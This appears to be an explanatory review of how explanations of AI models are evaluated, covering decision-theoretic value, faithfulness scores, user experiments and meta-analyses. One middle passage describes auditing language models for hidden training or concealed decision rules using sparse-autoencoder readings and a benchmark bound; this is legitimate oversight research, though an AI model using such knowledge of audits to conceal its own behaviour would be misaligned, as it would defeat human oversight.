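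The human-complementary measure can also guide the design of explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) modified SHAP to show which inputs are responsible for the information that a person's own decisions lack. In an online experiment, people who saw the modified version alongside ordinary SHAP improved more on their unaided decisions than people who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. Because they saw two displays instead of one, some of the benefit may have come from the extra display rather than from its content.

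### Results on X-rays and reviews

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy example to real hospital records and chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the disease and a score of 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. They used blood tests to infer who was ill. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline R(∅). They took this as a sign that explanations could help with this task.

They then compared four explanations of a model that predicts heart dysfunction from the X-rays: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different one. The similar patients had more independent value than LIME or SHAP. All four fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray.

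The human-complementary value also came to about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions captured very little of what was available. But Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a set of rules to the findings in radiologists' reports instead of using doctors' actual decisions about biopsies, so the low figure may reflect the rules rather than the radiologists. They didn't measure a behavioural value for this example.

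Estimating the joint distribution is harder for X-rays than for a table with four entries. No two X-rays are identical, so each appears only once in the raw data, next to the correct answer. An ideal reasoner who knew that data could look up every patient and score perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into between 10 and 100 groups and check that the reasoner does about as well on cases left out of the estimate. As a result, R(X) becomes the best score for someone who knows only which group a case belongs to. People who see the original images could in principle beat that score, so Guo and colleagues advise also showing participants the grouped version.

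They also reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people judged short texts with help from an AI model. In the first, participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations they did poorly, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

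Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error for the three results overlap. Much of the benefit therefore can't have come from an accurate account of the model, and measuring the behavioural value of the real highlighting alone wouldn't have shown this.

In the second experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, which most people can do without help. None of the four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point, and some lowered it slightly. Nearly all of them had a human-complementary value close to zero when considered apart from the text. Guo and colleagues say that calculating this value beforehand, from a sample of unaided judgements, would have predicted that the explanations wouldn't help. This would be useful because collecting unaided judgements is cheaper than running a full experiment.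 But they made the prediction after the results were known, and the participants in both experiments had read the full texts rather than grouped versions, so the ceilings are only approximate.

### When the unknown is the model itself

The proof that explanations are redundant depends on a reasoner being able to work out the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. This isn't possible when the uncertainty is about the model. A language model trained on toxic comments and one trained on clean text may give the same reply to a question while their activations differ, and nobody could infer that difference from the reply. A *white-box tool*, which reads a model's internal workings, can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information.

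Guo and colleagues' second main example is of this kind. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they chose one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor, another language model (Qwen3-14B), had to determine whether the chosen model was the one trained on toxic comments, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The explanation listed one to five of the most important entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, each described in words.

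The upper bound in this case has to include the model's output and internals. The researchers assigned texts to models at random, so the input text doesn't indicate which model is running. R(X) therefore equals R(∅), and the formula R(X) − R(∅) would give an upper bound of zero. Hullman's claim that the choice of explanation method doesn't affect the upper bound holds in an audit only for a reasoner who can inspect the whole model and calculate what any tool would show. An auditor who sees only texts can get information from one tool that another leaves out.

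With three dictionary entries, the explanation alone gave an ideal reasoner about 96% of the attainable value, and further entries added almost nothing. Qwen benefited much less, as one or two entries didn't improve its accuracy, and three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Its accuracy kept rising after the available information had levelled off, and Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen was failing to use much of that information.

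Some of that shortfall may have arisen because Qwen was asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", not how it had been trained, and wasn't told how often each model came up. Qwen was told to act as a security analyst only in the version with explanations, though this probably mattered little, since accuracy didn't change with one entry. The experiment involved no human auditors, so the behavioural values describe only Qwen.

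How much could a white-box tool add at best? Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove an upper limit, as part of a benchmark that tests such tools on models with hidden decision rules. Their auditor tries to predict a model's yes-or-no decision Y on a new input X. The auditor already has a record D of the model's past inputs and decisions, and any explanation V that the model has given of itself in words. A white-box tool then adds a reading W. If Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, together with the new input, then

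0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The quantity I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows D, V and X. The left-hand inequality holds because an ideal auditor can always ignore the reading.

The right-hand side follows from how the reading changes the probability that an ideal auditor gives to "yes". The auditor always predicts the more likely answer, so the chance of being right is one half plus the distance between that probability and one half. The reading can raise accuracy only by changing the probability, and the gain is at most the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this average change in terms of the information in the reading.

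Suppose the auditor considers the model equally likely to output yes or no, and the tool indicates the right answer 80% of the time. The auditor's best possible accuracy then rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The mutual information is about 0.193 in natural-logarithm units, so the formula limits the gain to √0.096, or about 0.31, just above the true gain of 0.30.

If the model has already stated its rule truthfully, V and X determine the decision, so the mutual information is zero and no white-box tool can improve the prediction. Zhong and colleagues warn that a tool's apparent success may not come from reading the model's internals when an auditor could have learned the model's behaviour just by questioning it.

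The limit can also be far above the real gain. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure the model will answer yes, and a reading moves this to either 95% or 60%. The reading is informative, but the auditor predicts yes in both cases and so is right just as often as without it. Likewise, the scan was worthless when leaving a patient alone scored 0.7, because neither result would have changed the decision.

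### A known answer and an agreed score

Guo and colleagues say that their method applies to any use of an explanation where there is a definite true state that the decision-maker is uncertain about when acting. This includes decisions outside medicine, such as whether a refused loan applicant should follow a counterfactual's advice. Here the state is whether the bank would approve the loan if the applicant followed the advice, and the utility weighs the loan against the effort.

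To calculate an explanation's value, researchers need cases in which they know the true outcome, and ordinary practice often doesn't supply them. A hospital that does biopsies only on patients with high scan scores never learns how many of the others were ill. Similarly, a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The utility function can be harder still, because someone has to choose it. In the biopsy example, the score of 0.5 for leaving a patient alone determines how many needless biopsies are worth one detected disease, and patients may disagree with their hospital about that. Guo and colleagues suggest considering a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case, which also lets researchers compare methods across many decision problems. But the range can't be too wide. The scan in the example is useless to anyone who would do a biopsy at a 5% chance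 of disease, or only at a 70% chance, so its worst-case value over all thresholds is zero.

Some goals don't fit the formula easily, even when people agree on them. The utility function scores each decision separately and then averages the scores. A gap between groups is a difference in their error rates across many decisions, so it can't be scored for a single refusal.

Participants in an experiment also have to know the rules. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can blame participants' poor scores on bias only if they gave participants all the information an ideal reasoner would need. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 gave participants that information in at least one condition. A doctor who hasn't seen the scoring rule may reasonably assume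 that missing a disease is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. That doctor would appear to misuse the scan under the 0.5 rule, and researchers might wrongly blame the explanation.

Readers of Hullman's blog post raised a different objection, that people may deserve an explanation even if it lowers their score. One imagined an AI counsellor that correctly warns a student that she is likely to regret majoring in physics. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would have made their decisions worse, as measured by later regret, but the reader thought the students should still have it. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should account for the value of explanations when researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

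## The case for judging explanations by their own properties

The reader who imagined the physics student thought a true explanation could be worth having even if it led to a worse decision. Researchers who judge explanations by their own properties similarly ask whether an explanation describes the model correctly, and treat what people do with it as a separate matter. Some hold this view because they think people have a right to the real reasons for decisions about them.

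Judging explanations by their own properties also has practical advantages. A computer can calculate faithfulness scores for thousands of explanations overnight, whereas a trial like the one by Jesus and colleagues depends on how much time professionals can spare. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether an explanation is for an engineer, an applicant or a regulator. They can also use property scores to identify explanations that help people only by accident.

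### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Suppose a bank trains a language model on the reasons loan officers wrote for past refusals, then uses it to explain each new refusal by a separate lending model. Its explanations would sound like a loan officer's, but nothing in the training would connect them to how the lending model made its decision.

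Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakenly believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. An obviously poor explanation might at least make the judge suspicious.

Some researchers want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to checking whether a tool highlights the same words a person would, because when a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should show the mistaken reasoning.

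The remaining tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests relied on three assumptions: that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, that a model which decides similar cases similarly also reasons about them similarly, and that some inputs matter more than others and contribute independently. All three can be false. The first would be false if two lending models refused exactly the same applicants, one because of their postcodes and the other because of their incomes, which happened to match the postcodes.

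### How a deletion score works

A common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.90, and two tools rank her four inputs by importance. The tester replaces her details with an average applicant's, one at a time, in the order each tool gives:

| Step | Tool A's order | Refusal score | Tool B's order | Refusal score |
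|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account balance | 0.50 | Salary | 0.80 |
| 2 | Missed payments | 0.30 | Age | 0.80 |
| 3 | Salary | 0.20 | Missed payments | 0.60 |
| 4 | Age | 0.20 | Account balance | 0.20 |

In its simplest form, the *deletion score* is the average of the model's scores after each step. Tool A's is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.30, and tool B's is 0.60. A lower score is better because it means the tool ranked the inputs the model depended on near the top. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better, which would give 0.70 for tool A and 0.40 for tool B.

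Two related measures are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the tester removes only the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when the tester keeps only those inputs. Tool A ranks the account balance first. Removing it lowers the refusal score by 0.40, while keeping it and replacing everything else leaves a score of 0.60, as the third step for tool B shows.

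These numbers depend on what the tester puts in place of a removed input. If the tester set the applicant's balance to zero instead of the average, her refusal score would probably rise, and her real balance would seem to have counted in her favour. Setting her age to zero would describe an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. Colin and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement also favours explanation methods that use the same one in their own calculations. The tester could retrain the model after each removal so that it can handle the missing input, but would then no longer be examining the model that made the decision.

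In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues list the replacement value and the definition of "importance" among the details that researchers have to settle before an attribution has a precise meaning. Comparing the applicant with the average applicant answers a different question from comparing her with people the bank narrowly accepted, and she would probably find the second comparison more useful. A researcher can calculate a faithfulness score without naming a goal, but still has to make choices that a goal would help to settle.

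Faithfulness scores don't always agree, as Shanklin and colleagues showed with a pair of explanations. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how a larger set of scores ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. Several scores ranked the methods very similarly, but two showed no correlation with the others. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore safer when it is based on several scores.

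Jacovi and Goldberg accept that nobody is likely to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to work out when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". This concedes something to those who judge explanations by their contribution to other goals, since how much faithfulness is sufficient depends on what the explanation is for.

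### A false explanation that helps

Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a list of invented reasons next to each of its model's recommendations. The officers find the reasons odd, so they recheck the applicants' files and catch more of the model's mistakes. The list is a success judged by its results, but it contains no information about the model, and any officer who believes it is wrong about why the model refuses people.

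Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a subtler case, in which a tool highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. The tool actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. They judge the answers better with the tool, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached them.

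Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness. This contradicts the weak version of the outcome view, which treats better performance as a sign that the explanation contained true information about the model.

Comparing an explanation with a random one would expose the invented reasons but not the punctuation tool. Random highlighting would have no connection with the model's mistakes, so it would help users less than the tool would. A deletion test would easily expose the tool, since removing a few commas would rarely change the model's answer. Researchers therefore have a reason to measure faithfulness even after a successful trial with users.

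Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that the punctuation tool is valuable because it somehow detects when the model is wrong, so the bank should keep it and display the result as a warning. The tool's false explanations would matter for other tasks. An engineer who used the highlighted words to try to repair the model would fail, so a test on that task would reveal the fault. But nobody can test an explanation on everything people might later use it for. Advocates of faithfulness see it as protection in the untested cases, though whether it provides that protection is a factual question.

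Experiments with false explanations have had mixed results. Random highlighting helped people in the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified birds less accurately when the AI's explanations were deliberately wrong, and non-experts were affected most. In another, on architectural styles, wrong explanations also left people worse at the task when they later did it alone.

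### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin takes the demand for faithfulness further than most, arguing that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful because one that matched the model in every respect would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a lending model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones. A short rule list avoids this problem because people can read the same rules that produced the decision.

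Rudin also denied that interpretable models usually predict less accurately, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that uses only a defendant's age, sex and number of past offences. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk model used by some US courts.

Jesus and colleagues disagree about accuracy. They say that simple models are generally much less accurate than neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and that complexity is a real limitation only in a few high-stakes tasks such as credit scoring. Whatever is true in general, a bank can train both kinds of model on its own records to see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the simple one.

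Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Some researchers regarded *attention*, the part of a language model that assigns weights to words, as readable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues likewise want researchers to evaluate readable models and post-hoc explanations in the same way.

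The attention example is a weak objection to a three-rule list, because the whole calculation is visible. But a judge who can follow the rules may still not know whether to rely on them. The judge could see that the model predicts rearrest because a defendant is male and 19, but not whether young men's arrests reflect their behaviour or where the police patrol. Rudin's argument establishes that readable models give faithful explanations, but not how much reading them improves people's decisions.

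### Understanding as an aim in itself

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives another reason not to judge all explanations by their uses. Bau, who leads an interpretability research group, wrote it in response to the Google DeepMind team's pragmatic programme. He compared the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen had learned to grind fine glass into lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to improve the telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because it let them see distant ships hours earlier. Galileo then turned from this practical use to the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

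Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. People have long had only one good example of rational thought, their own, and now they have a second that they can take apart. Researchers could use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are. An accurate account of how a model represents meaning would be valuable for this purpose even if it didn't improve anyone's decisions.

One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to learn whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited the post. The example is also chosen with hindsight, because we don't hear about the people who looked through lenses and learned nothing. Commenters had a similar argument under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's account of its programme. One wrote that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted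 how their theories would change the world, and another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

The DeepMind team answers that a measurable task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they understand why a model behaves in some way can use their explanation to make a prediction that could be false, then check it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same programme, adds that such tests help researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that a true insight isn't necessarily useful. The two sides largely agree on the need for testing, but they differ over whether the question has to matter for something else.

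Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose standards that would suit Bau's kind of research. They want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, to hold up when researchers repeat the analysis under different conditions, and to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Researchers find a part of the network that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If all the doctors in their data are men, this part could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest that the model is biased. They can find out which it is by testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

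This test doesn't require users, but its result matters to anyone worried about bias. Lee and colleagues also report that many current explanations would fail such tests. In one case, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern linked to refusals in chat conversations, but the pattern didn't hold in ordinary web text.

Some critics worry that outcome measures will crowd out this kind of work. Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen metric. Yogesh argues that once projects are kept or dropped based on the metric, people stop asking separately what they have learned. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it still have to beat simpler methods that skip that work. Only projects that beat those methods survive, whether or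 not they produced any understanding.

Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder. Its developers at Anthropic warn that the model writing the descriptions could describe something that isn't in the activations. Yogesh thinks the tool might therefore fail both to help researchers understand the model and to improve the metric, and concludes that researchers should commit to one goal or the other.

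Researchers who committed to understanding would still face the danger, because they would need some way to measure progress. The DeepMind team learned little about sparse autoencoders from reconstruction scores, which measure a property without testing performance on a practical task. The team warns of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people try hard to improve it. The law applies to faithfulness scores as much as to scores on practical tasks.

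### Do simplified tests predict real usefulness?

This dispute would be much less urgent if property scores or simplified tasks reliably predicted how much explanations help with real work. Researchers could then run these easier tests and be confident about the results of testing explanations in real work.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simplified task with the decision it was meant to represent. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of each was above a certain percentage. The AI was right three quarters of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

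In the simplified version, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the real version, 102 other people judged the meals' fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone, and 74% with answers and explanations. The two kinds of explanation did about equally well overall. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time if they saw similar meals and 48% if they saw lists of ingredients. The simplified task's results gave no indication of this difference.

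People's opinions were no better a guide. Most participants in the simplified task preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while most in the real task preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though its explanations had made them worse at catching its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can skip it when making their own decision. They found some support for this when 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most participants in the simplified task had. The study covers only two styles of explanation and one everyday subject, although the researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

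The two studies of fraud analysts used the real task from the start. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, analysts who saw only the payment details were right about 62.0% of payments. Adding the model's score lowered this to 51.0%, about the same as guessing, since half of the payments were fraudulent. When analysts also saw explanations, they were right 56.5% to 59.7% of the time, depending on the tool. This was still less accurate than using the payment details alone, and the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

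*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* describes a second experiment in 2022 with the same analysts and more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal work, and the analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition. The researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. They counted a fraudulent $100 payment that an analyst let through as a $300 loss, and a genuine $100 payment that an analyst blocked as an $80 loss. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

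| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and model score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random inputs | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
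| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The real explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, and the fake ones did about as well. The analysts could tell the difference, since they gave the information they had much lower ratings when the explanations were fake. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with only the score. LIME also had the highest accuracy in the table and the greatest loss of revenue. The differences between tools may be due to chance, but they show how a ranking could change depending on which outcome is measured, even on the real task.

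The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the fake explanations last, when they may have already learned to ignore explanations. Neither fraud study calculated faithfulness scores, so we can't tell whether a more faithful tool would have helped more, but both show that the formal properties of a method such as SHAP don't guarantee practical benefit.

Colin and colleagues compared deletion scores with people's performance. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images with an AI model's classification of each. Some participants also saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods, marking the parts of the image that had supposedly influenced the model. All participants then predicted, without heat maps, how the model would classify new images.

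In one test, the model used the background of each image to distinguish wolves from huskies. By the final round, people who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, the most helpful method, correctly predicted the model's answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. In a second test, with two families of leaves, the heat maps helped less, and the most helpful method had been one of the least helpful in the wolf test. In a third, with two species of fox that the model often confused, no method helped.

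The deletion scores didn't predict these results. In the two tests where heat maps helped, the least helpful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps are limited because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. Even a perfectly accurate map that highlights a fox's ears is little use if both species have similar ears. However, Colin and colleagues tested only six methods, and they measured usefulness by how well people could predict the model's output, the kind of task that gave Buçinca and colleagues misleading results.

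Baer and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison could also hide a real benefit from faithfulness, because heat maps from different methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. They therefore made their own explanations and varied only the accuracy. 200 people looked at line charts and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The correct answer depended on whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. Coloured shading marked the stretch that supposedly mattered, and the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

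| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the explanations were almost useless once the overlap fell to 70%. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a small gain. Even with perfect explanations, many people did little better than chance, and only 14 of 51 correctly described what the AI was detecting.

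This is the best evidence here that faithfulness matters to users, because the researchers controlled faithfulness directly. But people doing the task had nothing else to rely on. A fraud analyst who sees a misleading list can still rely on experience, so the same loss of accuracy might do less harm, as the results with fake explanations suggest.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They also scored each explanation on seven standard metrics, such as how many details it changed and how close it stayed to the original case. The scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and the pattern varied between the three topics. Combining several metrics didn't reliably improve the match. The study had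 at most 30 explanations per topic, so it could have missed moderate correlations.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, and an explanation can be correct and useful without appealing to people. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of quality or correctness. If so, high ratings are weak evidence that an explanation is good.

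None of these experiments compared faithfulness scores with professionals' results in their real work, so the most important link remains untested. They do support rejecting an explanation that people would have to rely on if its score is very low, but they give little reason to adopt one because its score is high, or to choose between tools based on small differences in score. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical AI, similarly measures faithfulness by computer but requires studies with medical professionals to establish usefulness. The same caution applies to tools for auditing language models, which can score well when tested on their own and still be of little help to an auditor.

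### Simulated users

A possible compromise is to replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program that does the task with and without the explanation. The researcher measures how much the explanation improves the program's results. This takes little more effort than calculating a faithfulness score, but it requires a well-defined task with known answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest simulations as one way to test explanations on specific uses. In their example, an engineer worries that an image model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. To simulate this engineer, a researcher could train some models with the fault and others without it, then write a program that reports a fault whenever an explanation highlights the person instead of the racket. The share of models the program sorts correctly would show how useful the explanations are for finding that fault. The researcher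 could run the test on hundreds of models and compare the result with random highlighting.

A simulated user can be a fixed rule like this one, a classifier trained on past cases, or a language model, such as the auditor in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Jesus and colleagues note that some of the original tests of LIME used simulated users. They object that such programs often reflect their developers' intuitions about how people behave, and may give unrealistic results.

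Guo and colleagues' proof makes this objection more serious. An ideal reasoner who sees a model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from a post-hoc explanation, so a sufficiently capable simulated user wouldn't either. Any benefit in the simulation comes from the limits the researcher puts on the program. The explanation will look valuable if the program can see nothing else, but worthless if it can see everything and has learned from enough cases. The program also reads every explanation, whereas Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often avoid the effort.

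Researchers can check a simulated user by testing whether it reproduces existing results from people. For instance, a simulated fraud analyst should take longer with SHAP's explanations and make no better decisions. If the explanation's intended user is a program, such as an AI system that audits other models, researchers don't need this check because they can test that program directly.

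## Safety: whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

Simulated users are of limited help in studying safety because much of the danger comes from how people behave. A doctor in a hurry, for example, may accept a model's diagnosis without checking it against the patient. Researchers have tested thousands of people, including hundreds of clinicians, to see whether explanations help them notice when a model is wrong. On average they have found little benefit, although explanations have helped in some circumstances.

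### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can express over-reliance as a rate, and do the same for *under-reliance*, which means rejecting advice that is right:

over-reliance = wrong advice that people follow ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice that people reject ÷ all right advice

Suppose a model says whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and is right about 80 of them. A doctor makes the final decisions with the model's advice alone, then does the same for 100 similar patients with explanations added:

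| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 12.5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 |

The answer is always yes or no, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Without explanations, the doctor makes 74 correct decisions, 64 by accepting correct advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. With explanations, the total is still 74, but 70 come from accepting correct advice and only 4 from rejecting wrong advice. A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference, even though the doctor catches six fewer of the model's mistakes with explanations.

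If the advice is right with probability *p*, and U and O are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − U) + (1 − *p*)(1 − O)

When a model is usually right, *p* is large, so a small fall in under-reliance can cancel out a large rise in over-reliance. In the table, a fall of 7.5 percentage points offsets a rise of 30. A doctor who accepted every answer the model gave would reach 80% accuracy, so higher accuracy may only mean that people defer to the model more.

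A preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI's advice separately from how well they told good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all cases. They rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. Some participants also saw explanations in ordinary language. The version of the advice people saw affected how often they followed it, but not how well they distinguished right from wrong.

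### Comparing explained advice with advice alone

To measure an explanation's uplift, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value, researchers have to compare explained advice with the same advice without the explanation. Comparing it with no advice at all can be very misleading. In the experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues, explained advice produced a gain of 28 points over no advice, but 22 of those points came from the AI's answers.

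Early experiments that compared AI advice with and without explanations found little evidence that the explanations helped. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, but found only inconclusive evidence that adding explanations improved accuracy further.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews two well-known studies from 2021. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people judged the sentiment of texts and answered logic questions with help from an AI that explained its answers. These teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, people estimated apartment prices using a model that showed how much each feature counted, and they didn't outperform the model.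 Fok and Weld also cite the second study as evidence that readable models lead to no better decisions than black boxes with post-hoc explanations. This counts against expecting the readable models Rudin prefers to make users safer.

### Combining the experiments

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is that meta-analysis. The 370 are measured effects, taken from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread among participants. On this scale, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations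 from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than "370 studies" suggests. The analysis compares results with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a benefit limited to certain tasks could easily disappear in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might interact with other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

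Vaccaro and colleagues found a much clearer pattern when they compared how well people and the AI did alone. Where people were better, the combination usually beat both, and where the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judging reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People identifying birds improved from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, doctors' own knowledge may help them catch a model's mistakes more than any explanation of the model would.

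Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the more useful comparison, between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone, using 33 studies of classification tasks with separate groups of participants. Advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice, but by only 0.09 compared with advice alone. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, these gains would be about five points and one point.

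The gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The benefit over advice alone was 0.28 in the weakest studies but only 0.05 in the soundest, where it was not statistically significant. The benefit did not differ significantly between lists of influential inputs, similar examples and counterfactuals. Haag measured only accuracy, so these averages could also hide a decrease in under-reliance and an increase in over-reliance, like those in the table.

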